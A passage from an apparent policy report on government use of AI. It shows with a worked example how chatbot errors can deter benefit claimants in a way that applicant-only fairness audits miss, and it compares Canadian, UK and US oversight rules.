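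A fairness audit could also miss this harm. Suppose 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 speakers of other languages are entitled to a benefit, and all of them ask a chatbot about it before deciding whether to apply. Wrong answers deter 2% of the first group and 25% of the second from applying. The agency then approves 90% of the applications it receives from each group.

| | English speakers | Others |
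|---|---|---|
| Entitled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Apply | 980 | 750 |
| Approved | 882 | 675 |
| Approved, as a share of applicants | 90% | 90% |
| Approved, as a share of those entitled | 88% | 68% |

The impact ratio is 1 among applicants, who are the only people in the agency's own records. Among people entitled to the benefit, it is 675/882, or 0.77, which would fail the four-fifths test.

An agency could look for misleading answers by putting questions with known answers to the chatbot every week, in several languages and in the words claimants use. If it introduced the chatbot in randomly chosen areas first, it could compare how many people applied for benefits in areas with and without it. It could also invite a sample of users to a full eligibility check by a person, which would show how many of them the chatbot had misled. This would cost more than reading chat logs, but logs don't usually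 contain the facts needed to judge whether somebody was entitled.

### Canadian, UK and US guidance

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies when federal departments use software to make or support an administrative decision about a client. Before launch, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements for notice, explanation and outside review, and at the top two a person must make the final decision.

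The questionnaire assigns points for risk, and a system with 51% to 75% of the possible points is at level III. The department may deduct 15% from the risk score if its answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available. A system at 55% would then fall to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Amsterdam would probably have earned most of the points for safeguards.

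The directive covers software that only supports a decision, so it should apply to a language model that summarises a claimant's file for the official who decides. A chatbot that explains the general rules makes no administrative decision, so the directive would normally not cover it. Canada's separate guide to generative AI covers chatbots and everyday drafting. It advises departments to start with low-risk uses, check what the tools produce, and tell people when they are dealing with an AI tool, but it has no equivalent of the directive's four levels.

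The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, replaced an earlier framework that covered only generative AI. It sets out ten principles and warns departments not to leave significant decisions to generative AI alone. The Playbook recognises that nobody can review a chatbot's replies before users see them, and asks for full testing before launch and regular checks afterwards. A separate transparency standard requires central departments to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with it directly. The UK guidance therefore covers GOV.UK Chat much more clearly than Canada's directive would cover a similar chatbot. But the Playbook sets no minimum accuracy, so an accuracy of 76% might have satisfied it as well as 90%.

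In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-21, a memo on federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them, and offer people human review and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

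| Guidance | Scoring | Drafting | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Binding | Binding if the text supports a decision about a client | Mostly outside |
| Canada's generative AI guide | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| UK AI Playbook | Advice | Advice | Advice, including tests before and after launch |
| US memo | Binding if a principal basis for the decision | Unclear for summaries | Unclear, and probably outside for general information |

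The US test has the same problem as New York's hiring law, because an official who reads a summary and then decides can say their own judgment was the principal basis. A right to appeal also does not help someone who never applied.

The memo binds federal agencies, but states run SNAP, often through counties. *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) cites a figure from 2024, when 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available. It advises states to decide whether to use AI for a task before working out how. In Amsterdam, the benefit recipients asked whether to use AI in the autumn of 2021, when the city had already spent two years on the design.
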